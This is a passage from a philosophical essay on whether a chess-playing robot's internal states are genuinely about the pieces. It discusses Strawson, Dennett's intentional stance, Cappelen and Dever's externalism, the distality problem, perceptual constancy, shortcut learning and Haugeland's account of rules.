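
Bourget also proposes that some unconscious states derive their content from conscious ones, which would exclude the robot because it has no conscious states. In support, he observes that low-level systems do not seem to have aboutness when we imagine them outside the organism. This observation may be misleading, though, because a piece of visual system on a laboratory bench no longer guides anything, whereas the robot's network still guides an arm.

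### Strawson's cube-collecting robots

Strawson tests his view on robots that resemble the four in this discussion. Luke's makers programmed it to collect blue cubes from a room full of coloured shapes. A second robot got the same program from a freak burst of radiation, and a third learned the task. Fluke is physically identical to Luke but formed by cosmic accident, and the third robot also has an accidental twin. None of them has any experience.

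Strawson reserves the word "intentionality" for conscious awareness, so he denies it to all five. He is willing to grant them "aboutness" in a much looser sense, in which photographs and reflections in puddles are about things. He doesn't mind if others limit it to the robots that people designed. He says Luke's states have everything that intentionality requires except experience.

This loose aboutness is weaker than the kind at issue in the question about the chess robot. Strawson holds that nothing can represent what does not exist, so when a detector mistakes a bishop's head for a pawn, its label is not about any pawn. He suggests that at most it could be said to represent a type of thing. He also holds that nothing would be accurate or inaccurate in a world without experience, so the robot would be connected to the pieces but could not be wrong about them.

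Strawson refuses the robot more because he thinks that if anything without experience could have intentionality, a pool of water could. This is unconvincing, because a pool's reflections, like tree rings, don't guide anything and don't result from learning. A learning robot differs in both respects. Fodor started from the opposite assumption. In a 2002 email that Strawson quotes, he said that a robot's thought that it is raining need not differ from his own, since he did not think his thoughts were usually conscious.

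Strawson accepts that having just any experience is not enough for aboutness. He considers a creature that looks after horses very competently but experiences only colours, which arise inside it and play no part in its work. He agrees that this creature does not genuinely think about horses, and admits that he cannot say how much experience one would have to add before it did.

### If the robot is not conscious

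On this view, none of the four chess robots has original aboutness unless it is conscious. Whether programmers wrote a robot's rules or rewards shaped its network matters only if the difference affects the robot's experience. Horgan and Tienson hold that what happens outside the head affects experience only by affecting what happens inside it, so the duplicate robot would have whatever experience the trained robot has.

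The robots could still differ in derived aboutness. In the hand-coded and label-trained robots, the stored N gets its meaning from the people who chose the code. The reward-trained robot may have an internal state that no engineer knows about, but if Kriegel's account of unconscious states also covers machines, an ideal interpreter could give that state the content "knight". The duplicate's N has no maker, so by Strawson's reasoning it would not be about a knight. He says that a page that came about by accident would not be about Mount Fuji, even if it matched a real description word for word. The picture in the duplicate's camera would still be of a knight, because he thinks even an accidental camera takes real photographs.

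Recent papers on language models disagree about whether consciousness is necessary or sufficient for aboutness. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues that these models genuinely understand without having experiences, partly on the grounds that the same quantum-like mathematics describes how humans and models handle meaning. That is weak support, since the same equations can fit two systems even if only one of them understands anything. In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski argues that consciousness would not be enough for a model to mean anything by its words. His example is a person who consciously and deliberately copies hieroglyphs without understanding what they mean.

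For those who think consciousness is necessary, the robot's playing better chess would not help decide whether it refers to the knight. Searle considers behaviour irrelevant to what a mental state is, and no other test for consciousness in machines is generally accepted. The answer also depends on what consciousness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consciousness might itself consist in tracking the world or in the roles internal states play. If so, a robot with the right tracking or internal organisation would be conscious, and its states could be about knights. If consciousness instead depends on some special power of neurons, a robot with ordinary computer chips might never have it. The experience would also have to be of the right kind. A robot that saw a flash of yellow whenever its processor overheated would be conscious but no closer to thinking about knights than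 Strawson's creature is to thinking about horses.

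## The view that aboutness lies in how we explain the robot

An engineer can predict what the chess robot will do next, without settling whether it is conscious, by supposing that it sees the board and wants to win and then working out what it ought to play. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on this way of predicting behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that if treating a system as a rational agent lets us reliably predict a large amount of its behaviour, then it really has beliefs, and that this is all there is to having beliefs. On this view, the robot believes that there is a knight on g1 if that belief belongs to the interpretation that best predicts what the robot does.

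### Predicting the next move

Dennett compares three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will behave as it was designed to, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

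Chess shows how useful the intentional stance can be for prediction. Dennett notes that a typical position allows very many legal moves, but that perhaps only half a dozen are any good. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the robot always plays one of the best six. Someone who guesses at random among the legal moves has a 1 in 30 chance of being right, while someone who guesses among the best six has a 1 in 6 chance. Over ten such moves, the second person is nearly ten million times (5¹⁰) as likely to predict the whole sequence, without knowing anything about the robot's circuits.

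Dennett's main rule for attributing beliefs is to credit a system with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. By this rule, a robot with a camera over the board believes that a white knight stands on g1, but not that the knight has a chipped ear. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as bad light, and can arise only among many true ones.

This gives Dennett an answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose the robot labels a badly lit bishop on g1 as a knight and starts to carry it to f3, which is an illegal move for a bishop. A rational agent that believed only "this is a knight or a badly lit bishop" would take another picture first. The robot doesn't, so the belief that best explains its behaviour is "this is a knight", which is false. This answer assumes that the robot is rational, since a careless robot could have the weaker belief and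 move the piece anyway. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard only where he has to, and he doesn't have to in this case.

### Lecterns and Martians

The intentional stance seems to work on anything, but Dennett excludes cases where it gives us no new power to predict. His example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could describe it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew that, and we made up the beliefs to fit. With people, animals and complex machines, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

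That might reflect only our own limits. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to us than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors, but would not see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, the robot's arm could carry the knight to f3 along many paths, or an assistant could move it, and the game would continue as before. Someone who predicted every motor current without seeing that these were all ways of playing the same move would not understand the game.

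Thermostats still qualify, because Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the *unity condition*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and these episodes probably share no physiological feature that sets them apart from the rest of its behaviour. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat needs no such explanation, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. The chess robot falls between the two. Pictures of knights from different angles have no simple physical property in common, but a critic could say that the network is the single mechanism that unites them.

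Another complaint is that the theory doesn't explain why a system is predictable as a believer. In the comments on a forum post by jbkjr (2021), *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asks why a system should be predictable in this way, and why it should stay predictable in circumstances nobody has observed. If having beliefs just is being predictable as a believer, beliefs cannot explain the predictability. jbkjr replies that we can require an interpretation to hold in new situations too, but grants that we can expect this of a system only if we make assumptions about how it works inside. Shah's point matters for the robot, because a recogniser that reads its usual board well can fail on an unfamiliar set of pieces. Dennett accepts that how the machinery works is a separate and harder question, and claims only that we can discover the pattern in the behaviour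 before we answer it.

### From the thermostat to the chess robot

Dennett's thermostat can have about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to a different sensor and switch. So Dennett reduces its beliefs to a form such as "the A is too F", where the letters could stand for almost anything.

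He then adds to the device step by step. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also gets more tasks, including buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the device could do without internal changes, and so reduces the number of things that "A" and "F" could stand for. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

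We can build up the chess robot in the same way.

| What the robot has | Where else it would work unchanged |
|---|---|
| A switch under g1 that closes under a weight | Under a doormat |
| A camera and a network with twelve labels | In a factory that sorts chess pieces into boxes |
| The rules of chess and a record of the last position | Over any game with the same rules and similar-looking pieces |
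| An arm, fingers that feel resistance, and a way of recovering dropped pieces | On a solid board with such pieces, or in a very good simulation of one |

In the factory, the label "white knight" could just mean "goes in box three", but that reading no longer fits once the label also determines which moves the robot considers. Dennett adds that a richer system responds to new surroundings by changing to a state that suits them. OpenChessRobot does only part of this. If someone replaced the chess pieces with draughts, the program would find no kings and take another picture, but it couldn't start playing draughts.

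Dennett concedes that this process never leaves exactly one interpretation, even for people. A perfect simulation would suit the last robot in the table as well as a real board does. He chooses between them by looking at the system's actual connections. The thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is fastened to that boiler, and he thinks facts of this kind also settle which boiler a person is thinking about. So his theory still relies partly on causal links, after the pattern of behaviour has ruled out most of the alternatives.

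He also holds that there is "no magic moment" at which a device begins to represent the world. The thermostat does so minimally, a household robot more fully, and people much more fully still. Beliefs belong primarily to the whole system, and an internal state counts as a representation only because it helps regulate what the system does. The stored N in OpenChessRobot does this, since both the chess engine and the arm depend on it.

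### The coin detector and the sleeper's robot

The obvious response is that a robot's beliefs are still borrowed from its makers. Dennett's first example against this response is the coin detector in a drinks machine that someone moves from the United States to Panama. Dennett and Haugeland ask when the meaning of the detector's accepting state changes. Suppose its counter has reached 1,435,792 after ten years of American service, and it then accepts its first Panamanian coin. They ask whether it is right about a Panamanian coin or wrong about a quarter. They answer that it is right if the owner of the Panamanian franchise chose it to accept Panamanian coins, but that its first acceptance means nothing if it arrived by accident.

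Most philosophers would accept this for a coin detector but say that a person is different. When someone looks out of a window and thinks she sees a horse, there seems to be a fact about what she thinks that doesn't depend on what job anyone has given her. Dennett denies that people differ in kind from the detector.

He supports this with a second example. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie frozen in a capsule until 2401. Someone might put a road through a fixed building, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may have to bargain with other people's robots over fuel, and one of those robots might persuade it to abandon you. Those who think no artefact can have original aboutness must say that the aboutness of its plans is only borrowed from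 you, however clever it becomes.

But the biologist Richard Dawkins has described human beings as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot act for themselves, so natural selection has produced bodies and brains that preserve them, though those brains sometimes pursue other ends. Dennett concludes that if the sleeper's robot has only derived aboutness because it exists to serve something else, then so do we. He adds that when two accounts of what evolution designed a state to do fit equally well, there is no deeper fact about what the state means, and the person in that state has no special authority about it. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the comparison even though the biology behind it is uncontested.

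They can accept the biology and still resist the conclusion. Aboutness is derived only if its source already has some, but genes have no thoughts, and Dennett himself says that natural selection represents nothing. So if selection gives our states aboutness, that aboutness is original in the ordinary sense of the word. This reply seems right about the word "derived", but Dennett can still make the weaker, useful point that a system can owe its purposes to something else and yet have states with content. He would need another argument to show that our thoughts are as indeterminate as the coin detector's state.

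Dretske gave a different reply in correspondence with Dennett. He thought the sleeper's robot could acquire original aboutness by learning from its surroundings, but could not have it when it was created. Dennett answers that if trial and error can produce original aboutness within one lifetime, selection can produce it over the life of a species. That is a good answer for animals, but it doesn't show that a robot has original aboutness if its engineers foresaw everything, because foresight is not trial and error. Neither example answers Searle's reply that only a conscious system has intrinsic aboutness, because the sleeper's robot may not be conscious.

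### Whether a stance needs someone to take it

If the robot's label is about a knight because an interpreter treats it that way, the interpreter's own thoughts must already be about the robot and the knight. The theory would then have to either accept that her thoughts have original aboutness, which doesn't depend on an interpreter, or add another interpreter to explain them, and so on without end.

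Dennett answers that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Likewise, treating a chess robot as a believer would predict its moves even if it played in an empty building. No actual interpreter is necessary, so the regress doesn't start. He adds that Martians who observed and predicted us would have to treat themselves as having beliefs, even if they overlooked ours.

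The objection survives in another form. We can explain solubility by mentioning water because that explanation doesn't assume solubility. But a prediction is itself about something, so an account of aboutness in terms of successful prediction assumes what it was meant to explain. A defender could try to remove the predictor by saying that a short mathematical rule relates the position on the board to the robot's moves whether or not anyone knows it. But short rules also describe the orbits of planets, so the defender would have to explain what makes some of these rules attributions of belief. Dennett's theory is therefore better for identifying which systems have beliefs than for explaining aboutness in other terms.

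People debated the same issue in an online exchange about a tennis-playing robot. One participant argued that the robot keeps track of the ball and a brick wall does not, whatever the robot's designer thinks. Another proposed that a process is about something to the extent that learning about the process tells you about the thing. He accepted that this makes aboutness relative to an observer, since what you learn depends on what you already know. A critic objected that the measure also depends on how someone chooses to match states of the process with states of the world. Someone else asked whether the wall would keep track of a ball dipped in paint, because the ball would leave a mark wherever it hit.

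The painted wall is a good test, and it supports the first participant's view. If we scrubbed off the marks, the wall would return the ball exactly as before, but if we shifted the robot's record of the ball by a metre, the robot would swing at empty air. That difference exists whether or not anyone is watching. It shows that "keeping track" can describe the robot and not only our way of talking about it, though it doesn't determine precisely what the record is about.

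### What is in the suitcase

One might also treat aboutness as a loose everyday word and stop looking for a theory. In another online exchange, a writer on how brains model the world argued that a system that learns to predict its sensory inputs usually develops a model whose parts correspond to things outside it. He thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if they matched without this learning. He was happy to call the model "about" those things, but thought the word has unclear boundaries, like "sport". If someone asks whether chess is a sport, we can say how it resembles one without looking for a further answer.

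His critic asked how one can think about the contents of a closed suitcase. If it contains a sock and I don't know what is inside, nothing in my mind resembles a sock, yet I am thinking about the thing that is in fact a sock. The writer replied that I do know some things about it, such as that it is in the suitcase and smaller than a bulldozer, and that all knowledge is partial in this way.

This explains how an incomplete model can be useful, but most of what I know about the sock is equally true of an apple. My thought is about the sock because of the thought's connection to that particular suitcase. Similarly, when a player's hand hides f3 from the camera, the robot's entry for f3 can still be about the piece there because of the entry's place in the record and the record's link to the board. The suitcase is an ordinary case, unlike the question of whether chess is a sport, because people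 constantly think about things they know little about, such as whoever is ringing the doorbell. The writer is right that we needn't settle every odd case, but he hasn't explained what makes my thought about the sock.

### Cappelen and Dever's outside relations

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that the content of a neural network's output depends largely on its relations to people and surroundings. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rejects a woman called Lucie for a mortgage. She wants to know what makes its output mean that she is a high risk. The bank can show her every calculation, but the calculations don't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever compare this to examining the molecules of a banknote to find out why it is valuable, when its value depends on how people use it.

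Philosophers call this kind of view *externalism*. Cappelen and Dever take one version from Saul Kripke, who held that a name begins with something like a baptism and then passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to use it for the same thing as the last. SmartCredit has no such intentions, and it never points at anything. They conclude that Kripke's account includes accidental features of human beings, and that we should look for a more abstract pattern that machines could also fit. They suggest that training takes the place of the baptism. On this view, SmartCredit's output is about high risk because people labelled past cases as high or low risk, and a scoring program adjusted the network until its answers matched those labels.

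This leaves open which property the output is about. Suppose the labeller marks three safe borrowers as high risk by mistake, or invents some of the cases. The output could be about the property that all the cases with the same label actually share, or about the property the labeller meant to mark. OpenChessRobot raises the problem of invented cases directly, because no wooden knight appeared in its rendered training images, although the people who produced them had knights in mind.

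To choose between such theories, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. He imagines a man who looks at a woman and concludes from her face that she has three character traits, all of which she lacks. A stranger in New Zealand has all three. The man is plainly talking about the woman in front of him, because he can know something about her, even though reading "she" as the stranger would make more of his beliefs true. Williamson concludes that a good theory of reference maximises the knowledge of the person we are interpreting. Cappelen and Dever maximise the *interpreter's* knowledge instead, because we attribute content to AI systems in order to learn from them. For OpenChessRobot, this seems to favour reading the label as the labellers meant it, since an operator who does so can learn what stands on the real board. But the label's aboutness then depends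 on the labellers' intentions, and defenders of original aboutness say the same kind of thing about all machines.

Like Dennett, Cappelen and Dever are willing to attribute content to a machine without first settling whether it is conscious, and they give interpreters a role. But Dennett holds that predictive success determines what a system believes, while Cappelen and Dever hold that a system's relations to things outside it determine what its outputs are about. On their view, our interest in knowledge only helps us choose the theory of those relations, and an interpretation that predicted the robot's moves perfectly could still be wrong if it ignored how the labels got their content.

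In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start closer to behaviour than in their earlier work. They observe, for example, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and argue from such observations that it is a complete cognitive agent. They reject the complaint that such a system is "just" some low-level process, since a hundred-dollar bill is woven fibre and is still worth a hundred dollars. The same response applies to the claim that the chess robot is just multiplying numbers. But they treat what we observe as evidence of a mind, whereas Dennett thinks that having beliefs consists in being predictable in the right way.

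If the four chess robots behave alike, Dennett has to give them the same beliefs about the knight. Cappelen and Dever would treat the robots differently. They allow that the steps of an ordinary program can explain what its output means, as when a program tests a number for divisors and prints that it is prime. The hand-coded robot's rules could therefore give its labels content. The label-trained robot fits their account of SmartCredit. The reward-trained robot had no labelled examples, so they would have to treat its rewards as another kind of anchor. The duplicate robot has neither labels nor rewards in its past, and nothing has anchored its states to knights, although Dennett would predict its next move exactly as he would its twin's.

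## Whether the signal is about the piece, its image or its label

The wooden knight on g1 and its image on the camera's sensor both cause the signal "white knight", so a theory that a signal represents its cause still needs a way to choose between them. In the label-trained robot, the signal could instead represent what a labeller would write, because its network was trained to match words that people had attached to photographs.

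Philosophers call the choice between piece and image the *distality problem*. The piece is the distal cause of the signal, because it lies further back in the causal chain than the image, which is the proximal cause. Schulte's *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) treats it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects, not light waves or images on the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this view by pointing out that someone who saw a chair only as a stream of light would not walk over and sit on it. The difficulty is explaining what makes people's perception represent external objects, and determining whether a robot's could too.

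### Why information favours the image

Information theory cannot pick out the knight. If the piece affects the signal only through the image, a theorem called the *data-processing inequality* applies:

I(piece; signal) ≤ I(image; signal)

Here I is the amount of information, in bits, that one variable carries about the other. The theorem holds because someone who knows the image can predict the signal at least as well as someone who knows only what the piece is.

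The network that tells knights from bishops with 95% accuracy produces a signal that carries 0.71 bits of information about the piece. But the signal carries a full bit about the image, because the frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image and its two answers are equally likely beforehand. If a signal represented whatever it carried most information about, this one would represent the image rather than the piece. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that recent theories of this kind do place content at the wrong point in the causal chain.

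Taking more pictures only partly solves the problem. Suppose the program photographs the piece from three angles and stores the majority verdict. If the network's errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. The stored record then carries 0.94 bits about the piece and only 0.72 bits about the verdict on any one picture. But the three pictures together still determine the record, so it carries 1 bit about the set. Information alone therefore can't establish that the record is about the piece rather than the set.

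### What the arm needs

On Millikan's theory, what a signal is about depends on what its consumer needs. Light and retinal images do not feed a frog, so the frog's signal is about food. Similarly, a gripper cannot carry an image of a knight to f3. If the reward-trained robot earned its rewards by moving real pieces, its signal was useful because a piece was there. This answer is less helpful for the label-trained robot, because its network finished learning before anyone connected it to an arm.

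Neander's theory bases a signal's content on what its producer responds to, so she needs another way to exclude the image. She argues that a visual system responds to certain patterns of light as a means of responding to certain objects, and not the other way around, so the content is the object. This works for the reward-trained robot too, because responding to images was its way of responding to pieces.

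The label-trained robot responded to images first of all as a way of matching labels. If a person looked at a real knight and wrote "knight", the piece explains why that label was the right one to match. But OpenChessRobot's rendered pictures did not show real pieces. The network's answers to them matched nothing more distant than an entry in a computer file, unless we count the knights the programmers had in mind.

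Neander's rule can also pick out something more distant than the state should represent. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, describes an example of Schulte's in which an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolve to snap at red insects because they need potassium. The toad responds to red as a means of responding to potassium. Its visual state should therefore represent potassium under Neander's rule, but she wants such states to represent only visible properties. A knight's shape is likewise a sign of its role in the game, so the rule might imply that the robot's signal represents the role rather than the shape.

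Garson regards this as a separate problem. In the toad example, everyone agrees that the state is about the insect, but they disagree about which property it represents the insect as having. Similarly, "horse-headed piece" and "piece with the knight's role" describe the same object, whereas a knight and an image of a knight are two different objects.

### One response to many pictures

A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies away, although its image on the retina shrinks. This is an example of *perceptual constancy*, a steady response to one feature of an object while the sensory input varies. Frogs have it too, since they respond at least roughly to an object's real size. Early researchers thought that cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark spots were almost solely responsible for making it snap. Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot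 cast on the retina by a large, distant object but respond to a large spot cast by a small object close by.

Burge holds that constancy is necessary and sufficient for perception to represent anything. A recogniser that gives the same signal for knights at different distances and angles has some constancy, and it seems arbitrary to say the signal is about any one of the images.

Dretske had used similar reasoning in 1986. His example was ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down to oxygen-free mud. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into water containing oxygen, which kills them. We could say that the bacteria misrepresent where the oxygen-free mud is, or that they correctly represent the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing in such a simple creature settles which description is right, because it has only one way of detecting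 the mud.

Garson illustrates Dretske's solution with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either one produces the same internal state, so the state isn't specifically about the snake's image or its rattle. It could still be about "snake image or snake sound", much as the signal could be about the three pictures together rather than the chess piece. But the rat can also learn new signs, such as a smell, so no fixed list of sensations covers everything the state has the function of responding to, and the snake is what the signs have in common.

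A frozen network cannot learn new signs, so the list of images that make it answer "knight" is fixed. The list is enormous but finite, because a digital picture of a given size has only finitely many possible pixel values. Dretske's solution would therefore suit a reward-trained robot that was still learning, particularly if it could also learn to tell pieces apart by touch. It is less clear whether the solution works once engineers freeze the robot's network. Freezing it doesn't seem to change what the signal is about, so a defender would have to say that the earlier learning still determines the signal's function.

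Schulte avoids this difficulty by choosing the simplest normal cause, the one that we can describe with the fewest alternatives. "A knight" is far simpler than a list of millions of pixel patterns. When two causes are equally simple, as redness and potassium are, he chooses the nearer one. Garson objects that Schulte added the preference for simple causes only to get the right answer, whereas Dretske merely pointed to an ability that some animals have. Schulte defends his solution against this objection in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022). The objection has some force, but the frozen robot counts in Schulte's favour, because his rule gives the same answer before and after the freeze.

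Adams and Maher (2017), in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, doubt that constancy is enough for representation. A sphere looks the same from every side and a cube doesn't, yet it would be odd if people could represent cubes and not spheres. In chess, the pawn is like the sphere because it looks the same from every side, and the knight is like the cube. Burge can answer that a pawn's image still varies with distance and light. Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that constancy mechanisms often misjudge size in predictable ways and cannot correct themselves. Much like Bickhard, Adams and Maher require that the system be able to respond to its errors. They suggest that vervet monkeys might qualify, because there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls. The label-trained robot's network received this kind of correction during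 training, but nothing corrects it once it is frozen.

A more sceptical view is that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. On this view, a system starts to refer to outside things when a thought about the cause of an image explains its reasoning better than a thought about the image alone. OpenChessRobot does something like this when it finds no king on the board and takes another picture, which would be pointless if only the first image mattered. But the view seems too strict for frogs, which don't reason about causes but still respond to the size of the object rather than the size of the spot on the retina.

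### Knights with the same wood grain

Even if the signal is about the piece, training may have tied it to the wrong feature. Suppose a carver cut every knight in the training photographs from one striped plank and every bishop from plain wood. The network has an *outline* signal, which is 1 for a horse's head and −1 otherwise, and a *grain* signal, which is 2 for stripes and −2 for plain wood. The grain signal is stronger because the grain covers more of the picture. Both weights start at 0, and the training rule is the same as for the dim and bright photographs earlier.

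| After training on | Outline weight | Grain weight |
|---|---|---|
| One striped knight | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One plain bishop as well | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The network now classifies both photographs correctly. But if we show it a plain knight, the score is 0.36 − 1.44 = −1.08, which gives a probability of only 0.25 that the piece is a knight, so the network classifies it as a bishop. It also classifies a striped bishop as a knight, with a probability of 0.75.

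As with the frog's flies, we cannot tell from the training history whether the network was selected to detect knights or grain. The plain knight shows that the network responds mainly to grain, but not what it is supposed to respond to. On Neander's theory, grain is at least part of the content, because the network is sensitive to it and that sensitivity helped it succeed. If a reward-trained robot learned the same habit, Millikan's theory could still count its response to the striped bishop as an error, because the arm needed a knight. The labeller would also call the response an error, but by the labeller's own standard.

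Researchers call behavior like this a *shortcut*. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately produced one by training a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labeled 60 further pictures, choosing "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Shape and surface can also compete as cues without anyone intending it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while those of a standard network, ResNet-50, did so 22.1% of the time. Training the same type of network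 on pictures with randomly replaced textures raised its figure to about 81%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported 87% for a much larger network. The preference for texture is therefore not built into all networks, and an engineer could probably correct the striped-knight habit by adding plain knights to the photographs.

### Three tests

An engineer could put a photograph of a chessboard under the camera, replace the pieces with an unfamiliar set, or rearrange the names in the training data, either by swapping two names throughout or by shuffling the names at random.

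| Test | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a board | The robot keeps its labels and goes on reaching for the paper | Nothing in the robot distinguishes pieces from pictures of them |
| Photograph of a board | The robot drops its labels when its fingers close on nothing | Its record depends on solid pieces |
| Unfamiliar set | The labels go wrong and stay wrong | The network relied on how the old pieces looked |
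| Unfamiliar set | The robot works out the labels from how the pieces move | Its record tracks roles in the game |
| "Knight" and "bishop" exchanged throughout | The two outputs change places | The names come from the labellers |
| Names shuffled at random | The network is right on the old pictures and no better than chance on new ones | It has memorised names and tracks no kind of piece |

In the photograph test, the label alone doesn't settle whether the signal is about the piece or its image. A network that receives an ordinary camera picture will probably answer "white knight" whether the knight is wooden or printed. For the printed knight, that answer is right if the signal is about the image and wrong if it is about a piece. A good photograph can fool people too, and we don't conclude from this that they see only images. The robot's next step is better evidence. A hand-coded robot with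 a depth camera like Gambit's would probably not mistake the photograph for a piece, because nothing would stand above the flat paper.

Recognisers often do badly on unfamiliar sets. CVChess read only 65.17% of squares correctly on a different board, while a program that called every square empty would score at least 50%, because pieces occupy at most 32 of the 64 squares. But a recogniser may need little help to adapt to a new set. Wölflein and Arandjelović retrained theirs on two photographs of a new set in its starting position, and it then read 99.83% of squares correctly. The labels came from the rules of chess, which fix where each piece begins, so the network did not work out for itself which new piece was the knight.

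Tellex and Watkins (2026), in *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess*, describe trying a *Star Wars* chess set on ChatGPT 5.2 in December 2025. The system could read pictures of ordinary sets, but it couldn't reliably read this one and asked which figure was which piece. This is a single anecdote, but it is useful because Tellex and her nephew had the same trouble. They didn't know whether Chewbacca was a bishop or a knight until they picked up the figure and found a knight printed on the base. Nobody would infer from this that they had never been able to think about knights. So a robot that fails on a new set may be unable to recognise its knights and still have a signal about knights. Picking up the piece would be better evidence of such a signal than a lucky guess, because the robot would be treating its first image as incomplete evidence about something else.

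Swapping the two names throughout the training data would produce a network that detects the same shapes but calls each by the other's name. Freestone explains in *Semantics in robotics* that labels are conventions of human behaviour, which a robot cannot extract from its surroundings because they are not there. His example is an ornamental mug that looks just like a drinking mug and differs only in how the household uses it. Freestone would go further and drop aboutness from scientific explanation altogether. The swap supports only the narrower conclusion that the word "knight" in the output gets its meaning from people. It leaves open whether the state that detects the shape has a content of its own.

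New pictures matter because a perfect score on the training set is no evidence that a network has found anything in the world. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their networks learned to reproduce the labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs.

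A consistent labelling mistake would separate the piece from the label more sharply. Suppose the labeller writes "bishop" under every knight with a chipped ear, and the network learns to do the same. Its output for those knights is right if it is about what the labeller would write, but wrong if it is about the piece. The engineers would surely call it wrong and retrain the network, but they would be applying their own standard. The reward-trained robot has no labels to copy, so the label is not a third candidate for what its signal is about.

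### Whether seeing a knight takes the rules

A piece is a knight because of the rules of chess, and Haugeland gives a reason to think that a robot has to grasp those rules to see one. In a passage that Adams and Maher credit to his essay *Objective Perception*, he distinguishes recognising a thing from merely responding to it. Recognition has a definite object and can be mistaken, whereas a response can be described equally well as a response to several different things and is never wrong by itself. Haugeland thinks that the two features of recognition depend on each other, because a mistake is possible only if something settles what the recogniser was supposed to recognise.

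He explains how chess settles this in *Truth and Rule-Following*, another essay in his book *Having Thought*. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* summarises the argument. A player has *mundane* skills, such as telling the pieces apart and moving them, and *constitutive* skills, which let her tell whether what she finds agrees with the rules. Mundane skills alone cannot reveal a mistake. Suppose the robot labels the piece on c4 a knight, the opponent slides it along the diagonal to f7, and the robot labels it a knight again. These findings conflict only because the rules don't let knights move along diagonals.

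This also allows everyone to be wrong at once. Both players and the robot might take the piece on f3 for a knight when the record of moves shows that it is the bishop from f1, and their agreement would not make it a knight. Haugeland thinks a theory based only on what a community accepts cannot explain such errors.

OpenChessRobot has something that works like the second skill, since its program halts when no legal move leads to the new position. Haugeland also requires commitment to the rules, because a player who gave up a rule whenever it conflicted with what she saw would never discover a mistake. The program never gives up a rule, but only because it can't, and Haugeland would hardly call that commitment. It is less clear why this difference should affect what the label is about, since the conflict exposes the mistake with or without commitment.

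*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects instead that Haugeland's account does not allow the rules themselves to be mistaken. If all cats turned out to be robots, we would have been wrong about cats, but on Haugeland's account we would have to say there were no cats. The objection is serious for a general theory of perception, but it leaves open that the account is right for games, where the rules do define the pieces.

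For chess, the answer depends on what the robot is supposed to see. A robot that sorts pieces into boxes can represent horse-headed pieces without any rules, but to represent something as a knight in the game, some part of the system has to use the rules. In OpenChessRobot, the program and the engine do this. The network doesn't, and it would give the same output in a sorting factory. The reward-trained robot might never have needed the rules if it was rewarded only for putting a piece of a certain shape on a certain square. If its rewards depended on making legal moves with many different sets, one of its states might come to track the knight's role. The robot could then identify a bottle cap as a knight after watching it jump over a pawn.

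## Whether the robot can refer to one particular pawn

A robot that can represent something as a pawn may still be unable to refer to one particular pawn. White starts with eight pawns that look alike. Suppose White opens by moving a pawn from e2 to e4. "There is a white pawn on e4" is now true, and would still be true if a different white pawn stood there, whereas "This pawn is on e4" is true only if one particular pawn stands there. Philosophers call reference to a particular thing *singular reference*.

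### Two pawns change places

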